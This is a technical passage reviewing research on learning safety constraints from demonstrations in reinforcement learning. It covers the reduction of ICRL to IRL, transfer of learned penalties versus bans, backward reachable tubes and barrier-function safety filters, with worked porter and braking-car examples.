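CF-KKT's results illustrate how much the quality of demonstrations matters. In a simpler test, the constraint was known to be a limit on how far back a robot could go, and CF-KKT only had to estimate its value. From one demonstration per robot, it estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, when the true limit for both was −3. The Ant demonstration fitted the conditions for optimal behavior less well, which may explain the larger error.

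Artificial experts make both assumptions easier to satisfy. In the 2022 benchmark, the expert pursues the same reward that the learner receives and knows the constraint exactly. The 16 volunteers in the obstacle test are a rare exception, and even they had a simple goal and an obstacle in plain view. A more demanding test would record people at work, infer their constraints and then ask them about each one. Porters can easily say whether the ward is off limits or they just prefer the corridor. Scobee and Sastry's method suits this test because each constraint it infers bans a single state, action or feature. If a neural network represented the constraint, researchers would first have to turn it into examples that people can judge.

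## Whether a learned reward can replace a learned constraint

The porter who takes the corridor for a reward of 2, when the ward would earn 3, may be obeying a ban on the ward. A penalty of 1.5 for entering the ward would explain the trips equally well, because it lowers that route's reward to 1.5. If a penalty always worked as well as a ban, developers could use ordinary IRL to learn a correction to the reward instead of inferring constraints. This idea has some support, since learned penalties did well as baselines in Anwar and colleagues' tests and, at least on safety, in the 2022 benchmark.

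### The three nested problems of ICRL

ICRL is hard to tune because it solves three problems, one inside another. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, write it as a game:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, and J(π, r − λc) is the expected total reward of a policy π after subtracting λ for each unit of cost c. The whole expression is the demonstrator's expected total minus the learner's.

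The innermost problem is to train a policy that earns as much as possible, which minimizes the demonstrator's lead. The middle problem is to find the right λ, as in ordinary Lagrangian training. The outermost problem is to find the cost function that maximizes that lead, and each new cost function requires solving the other two again.

A fully trained learner always scores at least as well as the demonstrator, because it could copy the demonstrator, so the porter's lead can never exceed 0. With no cost, the learner goes through the ward and the porter's lead is 2 − 3 = −1. If λc is 1.5 in the ward, the learner can do no better than the corridor, and the lead rises to 0.

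### The reduction to ordinary IRL

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that λ and c appear only as a product. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.5 has the same effect as a cost of 1.5 with a multiplier of 1. Suppose the set of candidate cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members. A search over c then covers every possible λc, and the middle problem disappears:

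max over c, min over π of J(π_E, r − c) − J(π, r − c)

The proof shows that each problem's optimum is at least as high as the other's, so the two are equal. Fixing λ at 1 turns the three-level problem into the two-level one, so the three-level optimum is at least as high. For any c and λ in the three-level problem, λc is a candidate cost function in the two-level problem, so the two-level optimum is also at least as high.

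Hugessen and colleagues show that when rewards and costs are weighted sums of fixed features, constraint inference reduces to an ordinary IRL problem in which part of the reward is already known. The reduction relies on a minimax theorem, under which the game between the policy and the cost function has the same value whichever moves first.

The network in Anwar and colleagues' method does not meet the condition on cost functions, because its cost, 1 − φ, can't exceed 1. A network that can output any positive number meets the condition.

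The theorem does not determine the size of the penalty. Any penalty of 1 or more on the ward brings the porter's lead to 0, so penalties of 1.1 and 100 are equally good solutions. The choice between them has no effect while the robot does the porter's job in the porter's hospital, but it matters when the job changes.

### Modifications and results

Hugessen and colleagues recommend several changes to ordinary IRL. The most useful is to keep the cost positive, so that it can only discourage behavior. Their basic version clips the cost to between 0 and 20, which technically breaks the theorem's condition. The improved version uses an output layer that favors positive values and penalizes any cost on the demonstrator's behavior, which is assumed to be safe. The cost can still grow without limit everywhere else.

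They also train separate networks to predict future reward and future cost, as Lagrangian methods do, because the reward stays fixed while the cost keeps changing. Finally, they periodically reset the last layer of the cost-predicting network, because the agent receives the true reward from the start but only a crude cost, and may settle into unconstrained behavior before the cost improves. Neither change helped on its own, and together they brought only a small improvement.

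The tests used the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' 2022 benchmark, with five seeds and 5 million training steps per robot. The researchers measured the share of episodes with a violation and the reward earned before the first one. Across the five robots, the improved version beat Anwar and colleagues' method by a statistically significant margin on all four summary statistics for reward and on three of the four for violations. The results for individual robots were less clear. On three robots, at least one version of the simplified method earned significantly more reward with a similar violation rate, and on the other two the confidence intervals overlapped.

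The simplified method also worked with flawed demonstrations. The researchers tested it on Half-Cheetah with sets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. Both this method and the one from Anwar and colleagues kept violations near zero. The simplified method earned more reward, but the difference was significant only when 20% of the demonstrations were flawed. The older learned-penalty baseline earned no reward before its first violation.

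Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain in this comparison may come from the RL algorithm, because their agents learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) while the ICRL agents used PPO. They tried to run ICRL with SAC too, but none of the six settings they tested worked consistently across the robots. This could mean that ICRL is hard to tune, or only that six settings were too few.

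Like most ICRL methods, the simplified one explores by trial and error. Hugessen and colleagues suggest replacing this exploration with IRL techniques that learn from recordings alone.

A follow-up blog post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, tested the method in Duckietown, an environment for small self-driving robots. The known reward was for speed, and the agent had to learn from an expert controller to stay in the right-hand lane. On the larger of two tracks, it spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as an agent trained for speed alone. Agents trained on a hand-designed reward kept to the lane better but hardly moved forward. The learned correction was therefore a useful compromise between speed and lane-keeping, but the developers could not directly choose how much time outside the lane to accept. On a real robot, the trained policy made a few successful turns around the track.

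### Limits that require randomness

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some constrained Markov decision processes, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies.

The proof uses one state and two actions. Suppose a robot must go through one of two wards on each trip and may use each ward on at most half of its trips. The only policy that meets both limits is to choose each ward half of the time. For IRL to make this policy optimal, it must give both wards the same reward, because otherwise always using the ward with the higher reward would be better. But when the rewards tie, as in the earlier two-action example, using the same ward on every trip is also optimal, and that breaks a limit.

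This result is compatible with Hugessen and colleagues' theorem. The solution of their game consists of a policy and a cost function, and in the two-ward case the policy is the correct fifty-fifty mixture. The problem arises when a developer keeps only the corrected reward and trains a new agent on it.

An agent that maximizes randomness as well as reward, such as a SAC agent, would split its trips evenly between equally rewarded wards. Any other split requires an exact correction to the reward. Under the maximum-entropy formula, an agent takes an action 30% of the time if its corrected reward is 0.85 below the alternative's. If a new task adds 1 to that action's reward, the share rises to 54%.

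Banning actions outright avoids this problem. Removing the forbidden actions from an MDP leaves another MDP, which has its own deterministic optimal policy. If the environment is finite and some policy obeys the ban, a large enough penalty on forbidden actions makes every policy that breaks the ban worse than the best policy that obeys it.

### One penalty for two tasks

Lindner and colleagues' second result is that a single penalty can't always explain demonstrations of two tasks under the same constraint, even when the task rewards are known. Suppose the robot earns 1 in either ward on its first task, but on its second task it earns 1 in the east ward and 0 in the west ward. The limits force it to split its trips evenly on both tasks. An even split is optimal only if the two wards have equal rewards after the penalty is subtracted. The first task therefore requires the same penalty in both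 wards, while the second requires the east ward's penalty to be 1 point higher, so no single penalty can explain both tasks.

Kim and colleagues replied that the result does not apply to their method, which learns one constraint from several tasks but scales it differently for each. This scaling works in the example. If the east ward has a cost of 1 and the west ward has a cost of 0, a multiplier of 0 explains the first task and a multiplier of 1 explains the second.

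However, one rescaled cost would not be enough if a third task gave a reward of 1 in the west ward and 0 in the east. The cost would have to apply to the west ward instead, and rescaling can't move it there because a multiplier can't be negative. The learner would need two cost functions with separate multipliers, one for each of the hospital's two limits.

If the reply is right, a learned reward also loses its main advantage, which is that an agent can simply maximize it. Finding the right multiplier for each new task means solving a constrained problem, so the reply in effect supports using learned constraints.

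Lindner and colleagues also tested three ways of applying IRL, one of which received the true task rewards. In 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often the agent could visit certain squares, none of the three learned safe policies. In a driving simulator, the agents usually avoided crashes, which would also have reduced their reward, but ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. The agents broke the limits much more often when the researchers combined the learned penalty with a new reward, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

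### Learning speed and transfer

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared a learned reward correction with ICRL in theory and in experiments. Their first result concerns the number of samples each approach needs. For S states, A actions, a discount factor γ and an allowed error ε, the bounds grow as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

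reward correction: S × A / ((1 − γ)⁴ × ε²)

ICRL: S × A / ((1 − γ)⁶ × ε²)

The bound for ICRL is larger by a factor of 1 / (1 − γ)², which is about 11 when γ is 0.7 and 100 when γ is 0.9. ICRL has to estimate which of the actions the demonstrator avoided would have earned more reward, because it must forbid those. A reward correction only has to make the demonstrator's actions the best ones. Both bounds are upper limits on the number of samples needed, so they don't prove that ICRL always needs more.

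Despite its advantage, the reward correction can fail when the environment changes. Suppose the robot has learned a penalty of 1.5 for the ward, and urgent deliveries then raise the ward route's reward from 3 to 4. The corrected reward is now 2.5, which is higher than the corridor's 2, so the robot goes through the ward, whereas a ban would still keep it out. Liu and colleagues make the same argument in their survey, using a shortest-path problem.

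Yue and colleagues give an example on a grid of ten squares, one of them forbidden. When the goal gives a reward of 10, a penalty of 3 is enough to keep the agent off the forbidden square, because the forbidden move is worth 1.9 and the safe detour 2.4. They then double the goal reward and make movement unreliable in a few squares. The same penalty is no longer enough, because the forbidden move is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0.

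Their theorems generalize this example for hard constraints. If an action would have earned more than the expert's choice in both environments, and was therefore forbidden in both, a cost function inferred by ICRL continues to block it in the new environment. A reward correction fails if the new environment raises the value of a forbidden action by more than the margin that had kept it below the safe ones.

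The guarantee for ICRL does not cover hazards that offered the demonstrator no extra reward, and a needlessly strict cost function would also satisfy the guarantee. Yue and colleagues therefore also bound the loss in performance, assuming that the true constraint stays the same and the agent explores enough. The loss is small if the learned cost works well with the new reward and the environment's transition probabilities have changed little.

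The experiments compared the two approaches, a learned reward correction and learned cost functions, in four 7-by-7 grids. The reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning. In the new versions of the grids, it rose to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The reward correction matched the expert sooner in the original grids but led to unsafe policies in the new ones, where policies trained with the cost functions reached zero cost and matched the expert's reward.

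They also tested a soft constraint in one grid, changing only the goal reward. The correction remained safe at rewards of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 but failed at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The cost function was safe at all six rewards.

A learned cost function can also fail under a soft constraint if the environment's transition probabilities change. Suppose that, after discounting, the limit is 0.8 and a forbidden path has a true cost of 1. A learned cost of 0.85 also rules out the path. If the robot now enters the costly square on only 90% of attempts, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, but the expected true cost is 0.9, which is still above it. The demonstrations showed only that the cost was above 0.8, but its exact value matters in the new environment.

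The last test used Half-Cheetah, with rewards 10% higher and noisy sensor readings in the new environment. The reward correction again learned faster but did not prevent violations after the change, and the cost function transferred better. This test had only three seeds and used Hugessen and colleagues' basic version, not the improved one.

Learned rewards can transfer if the demonstrations are varied enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose which environments to collect demonstrations in, so that they need fewer, and prove guarantees for transfer to any transition probabilities. This helps when a robot does the same job in a different building, but it doesn't determine how large a safety penalty should be when the task reward changes.

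### Reusing a learned correction as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues argue that their simplification does not make the learned function any less transferable. The function is the same as an ICRL cost function up to a scaling factor, so a developer can use it as a constraint in a new task and find a new multiplier. Yue and colleagues' theorem does not refute this argument, because it applies to a correction that keeps its original size. Neither group tested a rescaled correction in a new environment.

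Liu and colleagues caution in their survey that using IRL to learn a reward correction and then converting it into a constraint may not save any work. Separating the cost from the multiplier requires finding the best multiplier, which amounts to solving the original constrained problem. For a ban, the cost's scale doesn't matter, so a developer could forbid everything with a positive cost. But a reward correction can also lower the reward of harmless actions that the demonstrator had no reason to take. If it takes 0.2 off the reward for the garden route, which the porter avoided only because it earned less, the conversion would forbid that route.

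To test this directly, researchers could learn a cost function by each method from the same demonstrations. They would then use both functions as constraints in Yue and colleagues' new environments, with a new multiplier for each. If the two led to equally few violations and equal reward, ICRL's middle problem would be unnecessary during learning, even for agents that later change tasks.

### Where the two approaches coincide

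A learned reward can replace a learned constraint when the requirement is a ban and the agent will do the demonstrated task in the same environment. Any sufficiently large penalty then has the same effect as the ban, and IRL is the easier way to learn it. A learned reward can also replace a limit when a fixed penalty makes the best permitted policy the only optimal one, as with the car whose reward rises more and more slowly as its cost increases.

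The two approaches differ when meeting a limit requires randomness, because no corrected reward can then make the safe policy the only optimal one. They also differ when the task's reward changes, because a penalty of fixed size may become too small, while a ban still applies and a limit can be enforced with a new multiplier. If the transition probabilities change, bans keep their advantage over penalties, but learned limits can also fail.

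Ray and colleagues hoped that prohibitions would carry over from building widgets to building doodads. For that to work, the agent has to treat what it learned as a constraint in the new task, whichever learning method it used.

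## What an inferred constraint describes

Whether a learned constraint still works in a new setting also depends on what it describes. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, a constraint learned from a driver who never hits a wall describes not just the wall but every state from which the car can no longer avoid it. The size of that set depends on the car's brakes, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another.

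### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Suppose a car is driving toward a wall at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A car with speed v and braking a needs v² / (2a) meters to stop, which here is 100 / 10 = 10 meters. If the wall is 8 meters away, the car has not hit it yet but will, whatever the driver does.

In control engineering, the failure set contains the states in which failure has already happened, such as the car touching the wall. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which failure is unavoidable. In this example a state consists of a distance and a speed, and the tube contains every state in which the distance is less than v² / (2a).

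A loaded truck that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² has the same failure set, because the rule is still "do not hit the wall". But it needs 20 meters to stop from 10 m/s, so its tube reaches twice as far from the wall at every speed.

The formal definition allows for disturbances such as wind. A state is in the tube if the worst possible disturbance would cause a failure even with the best possible driving. If rain might reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², the tube at 10 m/s extends to 12.5 meters.

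Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a standard way to compute the tube, treats the problem as a game between the driver and an opponent who chooses the disturbance. It gives each state a value equal to how close the machine will come to failure if both play perfectly. Without disturbances, a car that is 15 meters from the wall at 10 m/s and needs 10 meters to stop has a value of 15 − 10 = 5. The truck needs 20 meters to stop, so its value is 15 − 20 = −5. A negative value means the state is in the tube.

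### Why safe demonstrations fit both sets

Qadri and colleagues first prove a lemma showing that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube lead to the same optimal policies, whatever the reward. A policy that enters the tube will go on to fail, and the failure set is part of the tube, so the two rules permit exactly the same policies.

A driver who thinks only about the wall and a driver who thinks about stopping distances could produce identical recordings, so safe demonstrations alone are not enough to identify which rule the driver had in mind. The same reasoning applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube.

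An implicit requirement concerns which policies people would accept, so the failure set and the tube express the same requirement on the demonstrator's machine. The difference between the set and the tube matters when someone uses the constraint on a different machine.

The lemma assumes that the driver rules out failure even under the worst disturbance. A driver who expects the road to stay dry might wait until 11 meters to brake. The tube for a road that could be wet extends to 12.5 meters, so the recordings would then include states that it forbids.

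### Which set the learner returns

Since the demonstrations fit both sets, the result depends on the method. The main theorem covers methods that compare where the learner and the expert go. With perfect training, a single round is enough to recover the tube:

1. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that maximizes randomness as well as reward. This policy has some chance of visiting every state.
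2. The expert has the same objective but obeys the true constraint. The expert has some chance of visiting every state outside the tube and never enters the tube.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score c(s) = log(learner's visits / expert's visits), where visits are measured as shares of time.
4. Inside the tube the expert's share is zero, so the score is infinite. Outside the tube it is finite.

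If the learner spends 4% of its time in a state and the expert spends 0.1%, the score is log 40, or about 3.7. That is high but finite, so the state does not count as forbidden.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The learner has the expert's reward function and the same machine.
- The constraint is a ban on states.
- The classifier can give any state any score, and it knows exactly how often the learner and the expert visit each state.
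- The expert's demonstrations cover every safe state.

Full coverage is the hardest of these to achieve, because a driver has no reason to visit most safe states. Demonstrations of many tasks help, since only the combined trips have to cover everything. If the trips leave gaps, the learner will forbid safe states that it visits but the experts do not. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes a simple robot whose expert trips were concentrated around an obstacle. The learned constraint correctly ruled out the obstacle, but it also ruled out the open space farther away.

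Methods that use a model of how the machine moves and favor few constraints may return the failure set instead. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, for example, adds a constraint only if it rules out more trajectories. If trajectories are long enough, every one that enters the tube ends at the wall, so once the wall is forbidden, forbidding the rest of the tube rules out no more of them.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) also assume that the dynamics, the laws by which the machine moves, are known. Their method samples trajectories that would do better than the demonstration. It classifies a state as guaranteed unsafe only if every constraint that fits the data forbids that state. The states in front of the wall are not guaranteed unsafe, because the wall alone would explain why the driver avoided those trajectories.

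Because of this caution, the method can guarantee very little. In discrete time, the states it guarantees to be unsafe all lie in an outer shell of the unsafe set, no thicker than the distance the machine can cover in one step. A 5-by-5 grid has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four demonstrations reduced these to 256, and the better trajectories that the demonstrator had avoided reduced them to 3. No further task could have identified the correct set, because no better trajectory passed through only one of the two squares still in doubt.

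### An experiment with two simulated cars

To test the theorem, Qadri and colleagues simulated an agile and a less agile version of a car that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. The agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the less agile version by up to 0.7. Both had a base forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis.

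The two tubes differ because the cars can reverse at different speeds. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is faster than a disturbance along one axis can push it forward. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can carry it toward the obstacle at 0.5 until it has turned away.

For each version, they trained artificial experts with access to the obstacle's location and collected demonstrations of about 200 tasks with different starts and goals (about 150 in an earlier version of the paper). They then inferred the constraint with Kim and colleagues' multi-task method. Separately, they computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million combinations of position and heading.

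The true tube was larger for the less agile car, and the learned sets resembled the true tubes. The researchers attributed the errors to parts of the state space with few demonstrations. They also measured accuracy, precision and recall, but according to the chart's caption, they did so against the failure set rather than the tubes. The evidence that the method recovered the tubes is therefore mainly visual and comes from a single low-dimensional system. Measuring each learned set's overlap with both the failure set and the tube would be a stronger test.

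In practice, the network's scores ranged from −1 to 1, and the researchers counted a state as unsafe if its score was above 0.6. They had to choose a cutoff because bounded scores cannot reproduce the theorem's distinction between finite and infinite scores. A safe state that experts rarely visit can score above the cutoff and be counted as unsafe.

The agile car's tube was almost the same as its failure set. Experiments in this field commonly use agile systems, and Qadri and colleagues suggest that this is why other researchers had assumed their methods recover the failure set.

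### Using the constraint on another machine

Learning the tube can help when the constraint is used on the same machine. An agent given only the failure set gets no signal until it crashes, whereas one given the tube gets a signal as soon as it is too late to brake. Qadri and colleagues expect training a safe policy to take fewer samples as a result, but they did not test this.

If the car uses the truck's constraint, it must drive more slowly than safety requires. At 10 meters from the wall, the constraint limits the car to 7.1 m/s, although it could stop in time from 10 m/s. A trip that starts 15 meters away at 10 m/s violates the constraint at the start, so no policy can satisfy it.

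The car's constraint permits states in which the truck can no longer avoid a crash, such as 15 meters and 10 m/s. Qadri and colleagues warn that a less agile robot trained with such a constraint will probably enter unsafe states while it explores.

The final policy can still be correct. If the truck brakes from 15 meters, it enters the car's tube 5 meters from the wall, still going 7.1 m/s. A policy that keeps the truck out of the car's tube therefore has to start braking at 20 meters, just as it would if only the wall were forbidden. This follows from the lemma, because the car's tube contains the wall and lies inside the truck's tube.

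That result requires a policy that plans ahead and treats the constraint as a ban. A safety check that uses only the present state would let the truck continue at 10 m/s until it was 10 meters away. Even if the truck braked fully from there, it would hit the wall at 7.1 m/s.

Anwar and colleagues had concluded that learned constraints transfer to robots with different bodies. This fits the theorem if the robots can stop within a short distance, because their tubes are then all near the failure set. But *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) found that differences between training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. Its method trains the policy against an opponent that represents errors in the assumed dynamics. In the braking example, the opponent might weaken the brakes,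 so the car would learn to leave more room.

### Separating the rule from the machine

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each machine's demonstrations, and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. Each constraint forbids a tube of states that contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes also contains it and may be much smaller than any single tube.

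How much this helps depends on the machines. The intersection of the car's and the truck's tubes is just the car's tube, and adding more trucks would not change it. A vehicle that brakes at 50 m/s² would reduce the zone at 10 m/s to 1 meter. Machines with different strengths, such as one with good brakes and one with good steering, might do better because each can escape from states in which the other cannot avoid failure.

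Intersections also have a drawback when the learned sets contain errors. The intersection excludes a state wrongly forbidden for one machine if another machine's constraint permits it, but it also excludes a dangerous state if even one constraint misses it. If each of five constraints has an independent 5% chance of missing a particular dangerous state, the intersection has a 23% chance of missing it.

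Their other suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. Suppose the constraint can depend only on distance to the wall, not speed. Drivers who park creep to within a meter of the wall, so the learner has to permit a distance of 1 meter, and only the wall remains forbidden. The truck can then use the constraint and work out its own stopping distance.

Someone has to choose those features, which requires knowing something about the requirement in advance. Features that leave out speed work for "do not hit the wall" but could not express "do not go too fast near an unsteady patient". The new machine must also be able to match the expert's behavior as measured by the features.

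A learner can also model the dynamics explicitly, as in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Its method builds on optimality conditions that have separate multipliers for the laws of motion and for the constraint. The constraint's multiplier can be positive only where the demonstration reaches the constraint's limit. In the braking example, the laws of motion would explain the driver's early braking, and the learner would have to forbid only the wall.

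That separation depends on applying the conditions to whole trajectories. The neural network version applies them one step at a time, because whole trajectories are inconvenient for training on small random batches. This weakens the link between braking now and reaching the wall later, so the learned constraint may again include part of the tube.

Knowing the dynamics would also reveal deliberate safety margins. Suppose a driver going 10 m/s always starts braking 15 meters from the wall. A learner that knows the brakes can attribute 10 meters to stopping distance and 5 to caution, and would have the truck brake at 25 meters to keep the same 5-meter margin. Without that knowledge, the learner could only copy the 15 meters, and the truck would crash.

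### Safety controllers

Some engineers want the tube itself for a safety filter, which checks an ordinary controller's actions and changes them as little as possible to keep the machine safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and limits how fast the machine may approach the boundary. For example, a filter might limit a robot's speed toward an obstacle to half the remaining distance per second, which allows 1 m/s at 2 meters and 0.1 m/s at 20 centimeters.

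A filter works only if the machine can do what it requires. Under the same rule, a truck 20 meters from the wall at 10 m/s would have to brake at 5 m/s², twice its maximum. Engineers therefore need a set of states in which the machine can always remain, and the largest such set consists of all states outside the tube.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses Qadri and colleagues' result to find this set. Its method starts with a controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety, and demonstrations from an expert who departs from that controller only to stay safe. It infers a constraint from these departures, uses the constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains a barrier function on the labels. The table compares the resulting filters with filters trained on correct labels.

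| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, correct labels | Success, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

As the theorem predicts, the constraint on the pendulum task correctly marked most of the states that lead to failure, as well as the failures themselves. The learned labels worked nearly as well as correct ones on the pendulum and car tasks, but much less well for the quadrotor, a small drone with six state variables. Part of that gap came from a shortcut in training. Without it, the drone's collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had collisions in at least 65% of runs on this task.

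The filters were very sensitive to the cutoff score above which a state counted as unsafe. The researchers used cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the task, and recommend choosing the one that performs best on validation data. Developers who judge performance by collisions need to be able to recognize a collision, and recognizing a violation is harder when nobody has written the requirement down.

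*Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a barrier function directly while the robot practices. The method needs only recordings of the states an expert passed through, not the expert's actions or any safety labels. It reduced collisions in simulated navigation, and a real robot used it to avoid obstacles in layouts not used in training.

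The method needs no labels because it treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. In a simulation with no obstacles, the learned barrier function still formed a boundary around the expert's path. Since there was nothing to avoid, that boundary described only where the expert had been.

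## Using a learned constraint in a new task

A learned constraint that only marks where an expert went does little harm while the robot repeats the same task, but in a new task it can block a safe route. A learned constraint can also be too weak for the new task if nobody had a reason to go near some hazard in the original one. Ray and colleagues conjectured that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than rewards do. For learned prohibitions, this depends on whether the learner can distinguish what people must not do from what they had no need to do.

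Most research on this question uses demonstrations of several tasks in one environment, with a different reward for each task and the same constraint for all. Chou and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2018 and argued that a penalty learned from demonstrations is hard to combine with a different reward. If a porter goes round the ward and the learner explains this with a penalty, it can't separate the part of the detour that avoids the penalty from the part that suits the task. They therefore assumed that the reward was known and inferred only the constraint.

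### Why one task leads to too many bans

Kim and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method treats constraint learning as a game between a policy and a cost function. With one task, it works as follows:

1. Train a policy to maximize the known reward while keeping its cost, under the current cost function, no higher than the demonstrator's.
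2. Add this policy to the collection of all policies trained so far.
3. Choose the cost function that gives these policies the highest average cost compared with the demonstrator.
4. Repeat, and at the end keep the cost function that works best on data held back from training.

Nobody has to supply a threshold, because the demonstrator's own cost serves as one.

The porter in the earlier example could go through the ward for a reward of 3, along the corridor for 2 or through the garden for 1, and always took the corridor. A policy that always takes the permitted route with the highest reward would start with the ward. Once the ward was forbidden, the policy would switch to the corridor and match the porter, so no other route would need to be forbidden.

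But RL agents usually randomize their actions to explore. Under the maximum-entropy formula, the first policy goes through the garden on 9% of its trips. The porter never does, so a cost on the garden also helps to distinguish the policy from the porter. As a result, the method tends to forbid everything the porter never tried.

### Sharing one constraint across tasks

Suppose the porter also makes deliveries to a shed behind the garden. On this task the ward route earns 3, the garden route 2 and the corridor 1, and the porter always goes through the garden. For each route, the table shows the first, unconstrained policy's share of trips minus the porter's share.

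| Route | First task | Shed deliveries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | +67 points | +67 points | +133 points |
| Corridor | −76 points | +9 points | −67 points |
| Garden | +9 points | −76 points | −67 points |

A positive number means that a cost on the route would penalize the policy more than the porter. The number is positive for both the ward and the garden on the first task alone, but only for the ward when the two tasks are added together.

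Kim and colleagues' multi-task method does this sum for all the tasks at once. Each task has its own policy and Lagrange multiplier, but all the tasks share one cost function. The method also discards any cost function under which some demonstrator would have broken the constraint. Places that no task requires visiting, such as the basement, remain ambiguous.

### The guarantees

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one round of training yields a cost function with two properties. The best policy under it earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and its true cost is at most:

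demonstrator's true cost + ε × T

T is the number of steps in a run. The average regret, ε, measures how far the cost functions chosen in each round fell short of the best single cost function in hindsight. It shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue. If ε is 0.002 and T is 1,000, the agent's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most 2.

The reward part holds because the demonstrator's policy always meets the threshold, so the search for the best permitted policy includes it. For the safety part, each policy satisfies the constraint set by its own round's cost function, so that function cannot assign the policy a higher cost than the demonstrator's. If the policies kept violating the true constraint, the true cost function would separate them from the demonstrator much better than the chosen functions did, and the regret would be large.

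The proof does not require the demonstrator to be optimal, but it assumes that the true cost function is among the candidates and that data are unlimited. It also compares the agent only with the demonstrator, so an agent that learns from a careless porter may be equally careless.

To be safe on every possible new task, the learner would have to identify the true cost function. Kim and colleagues give a condition for this, based on occupancy measures. Each expert policy's occupancy measure is a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. Just as it takes three points to determine a plane in three-dimensional space, the learner needs as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. A 10-by-10 grid with four moves per square would need 400 of them. Every expert must also be optimal, use up the whole cost allowance and have some chance of taking every action in every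 state.

That last requirement rules out bans, because people who obey a ban never take the forbidden action. Even 400 suitable experts would not fully determine the costs, since adding the same number to every cost doesn't change how policies compare.

Kim and colleagues consider full identification unnecessary, because a robot needs correct costs only in places where its tasks might reward it for going. Their other theorem therefore assumes that old and new tasks come from the same distribution. With enough training tasks, the agent's average reward on new tasks is nearly as high as the experts', and its average cost is at most slightly higher.

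The number of demonstrated tasks needed can be very large. For runs of 10 steps, 1,000 candidate cost functions and an error setting of 0.1, the formula in the proof requires about 212,000 tasks for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability. Such bounds usually far overstate the number needed in practice. The more important limit is that the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, so demonstrations of linen deliveries support no guarantee about blood deliveries. The robot can also be dangerous on one task even if its average across tasks is good.

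### Experiments with one task and with ten

The single-task experiments used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, with either a speed limit or a boundary it must not cross. The learned constraint was a linear function of either speed alone or position alone. From 20 recordings, the method recovered the speed limit with an error of 0.006 and the boundary with an error of 0.000 after ten rounds.

Kim and colleagues also adapted Chou and colleagues' 2018 method, which collects higher-reward trajectories once instead of in repeated rounds. The adapted version had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. With the boundary constraint, its agent had a total cost 1,958 higher than the expert's, while the agent from the repeated game had a total cost 134 lower than the expert's. The adaptation replaced the original sampling procedure, which is impractical for runs of over 1,000 steps, so these results don't show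 how well the 2018 method itself performs.

The multi-task experiment put the Ant robot in a maze with ten goals. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. A network trained on a single goal learned walls that didn't exist, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. This is direct evidence that a constraint learned from one task can be useless for others.

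Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs did not help, whether by average or maximum. As the porter example shows, if only one of the ten experts needs to cross a square, the other nine networks may mark it as forbidden and outweigh the one network trained on the relevant evidence. A single network trained on all ten tasks together recovered most of the maze, and agents using it matched the experts in both reward and violations.

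The experiment shows that one constraint can serve many tasks, but all ten goals were in the training data, so it doesn't measure how well the constraint works for a new goal.

### Learning without knowing the rewards

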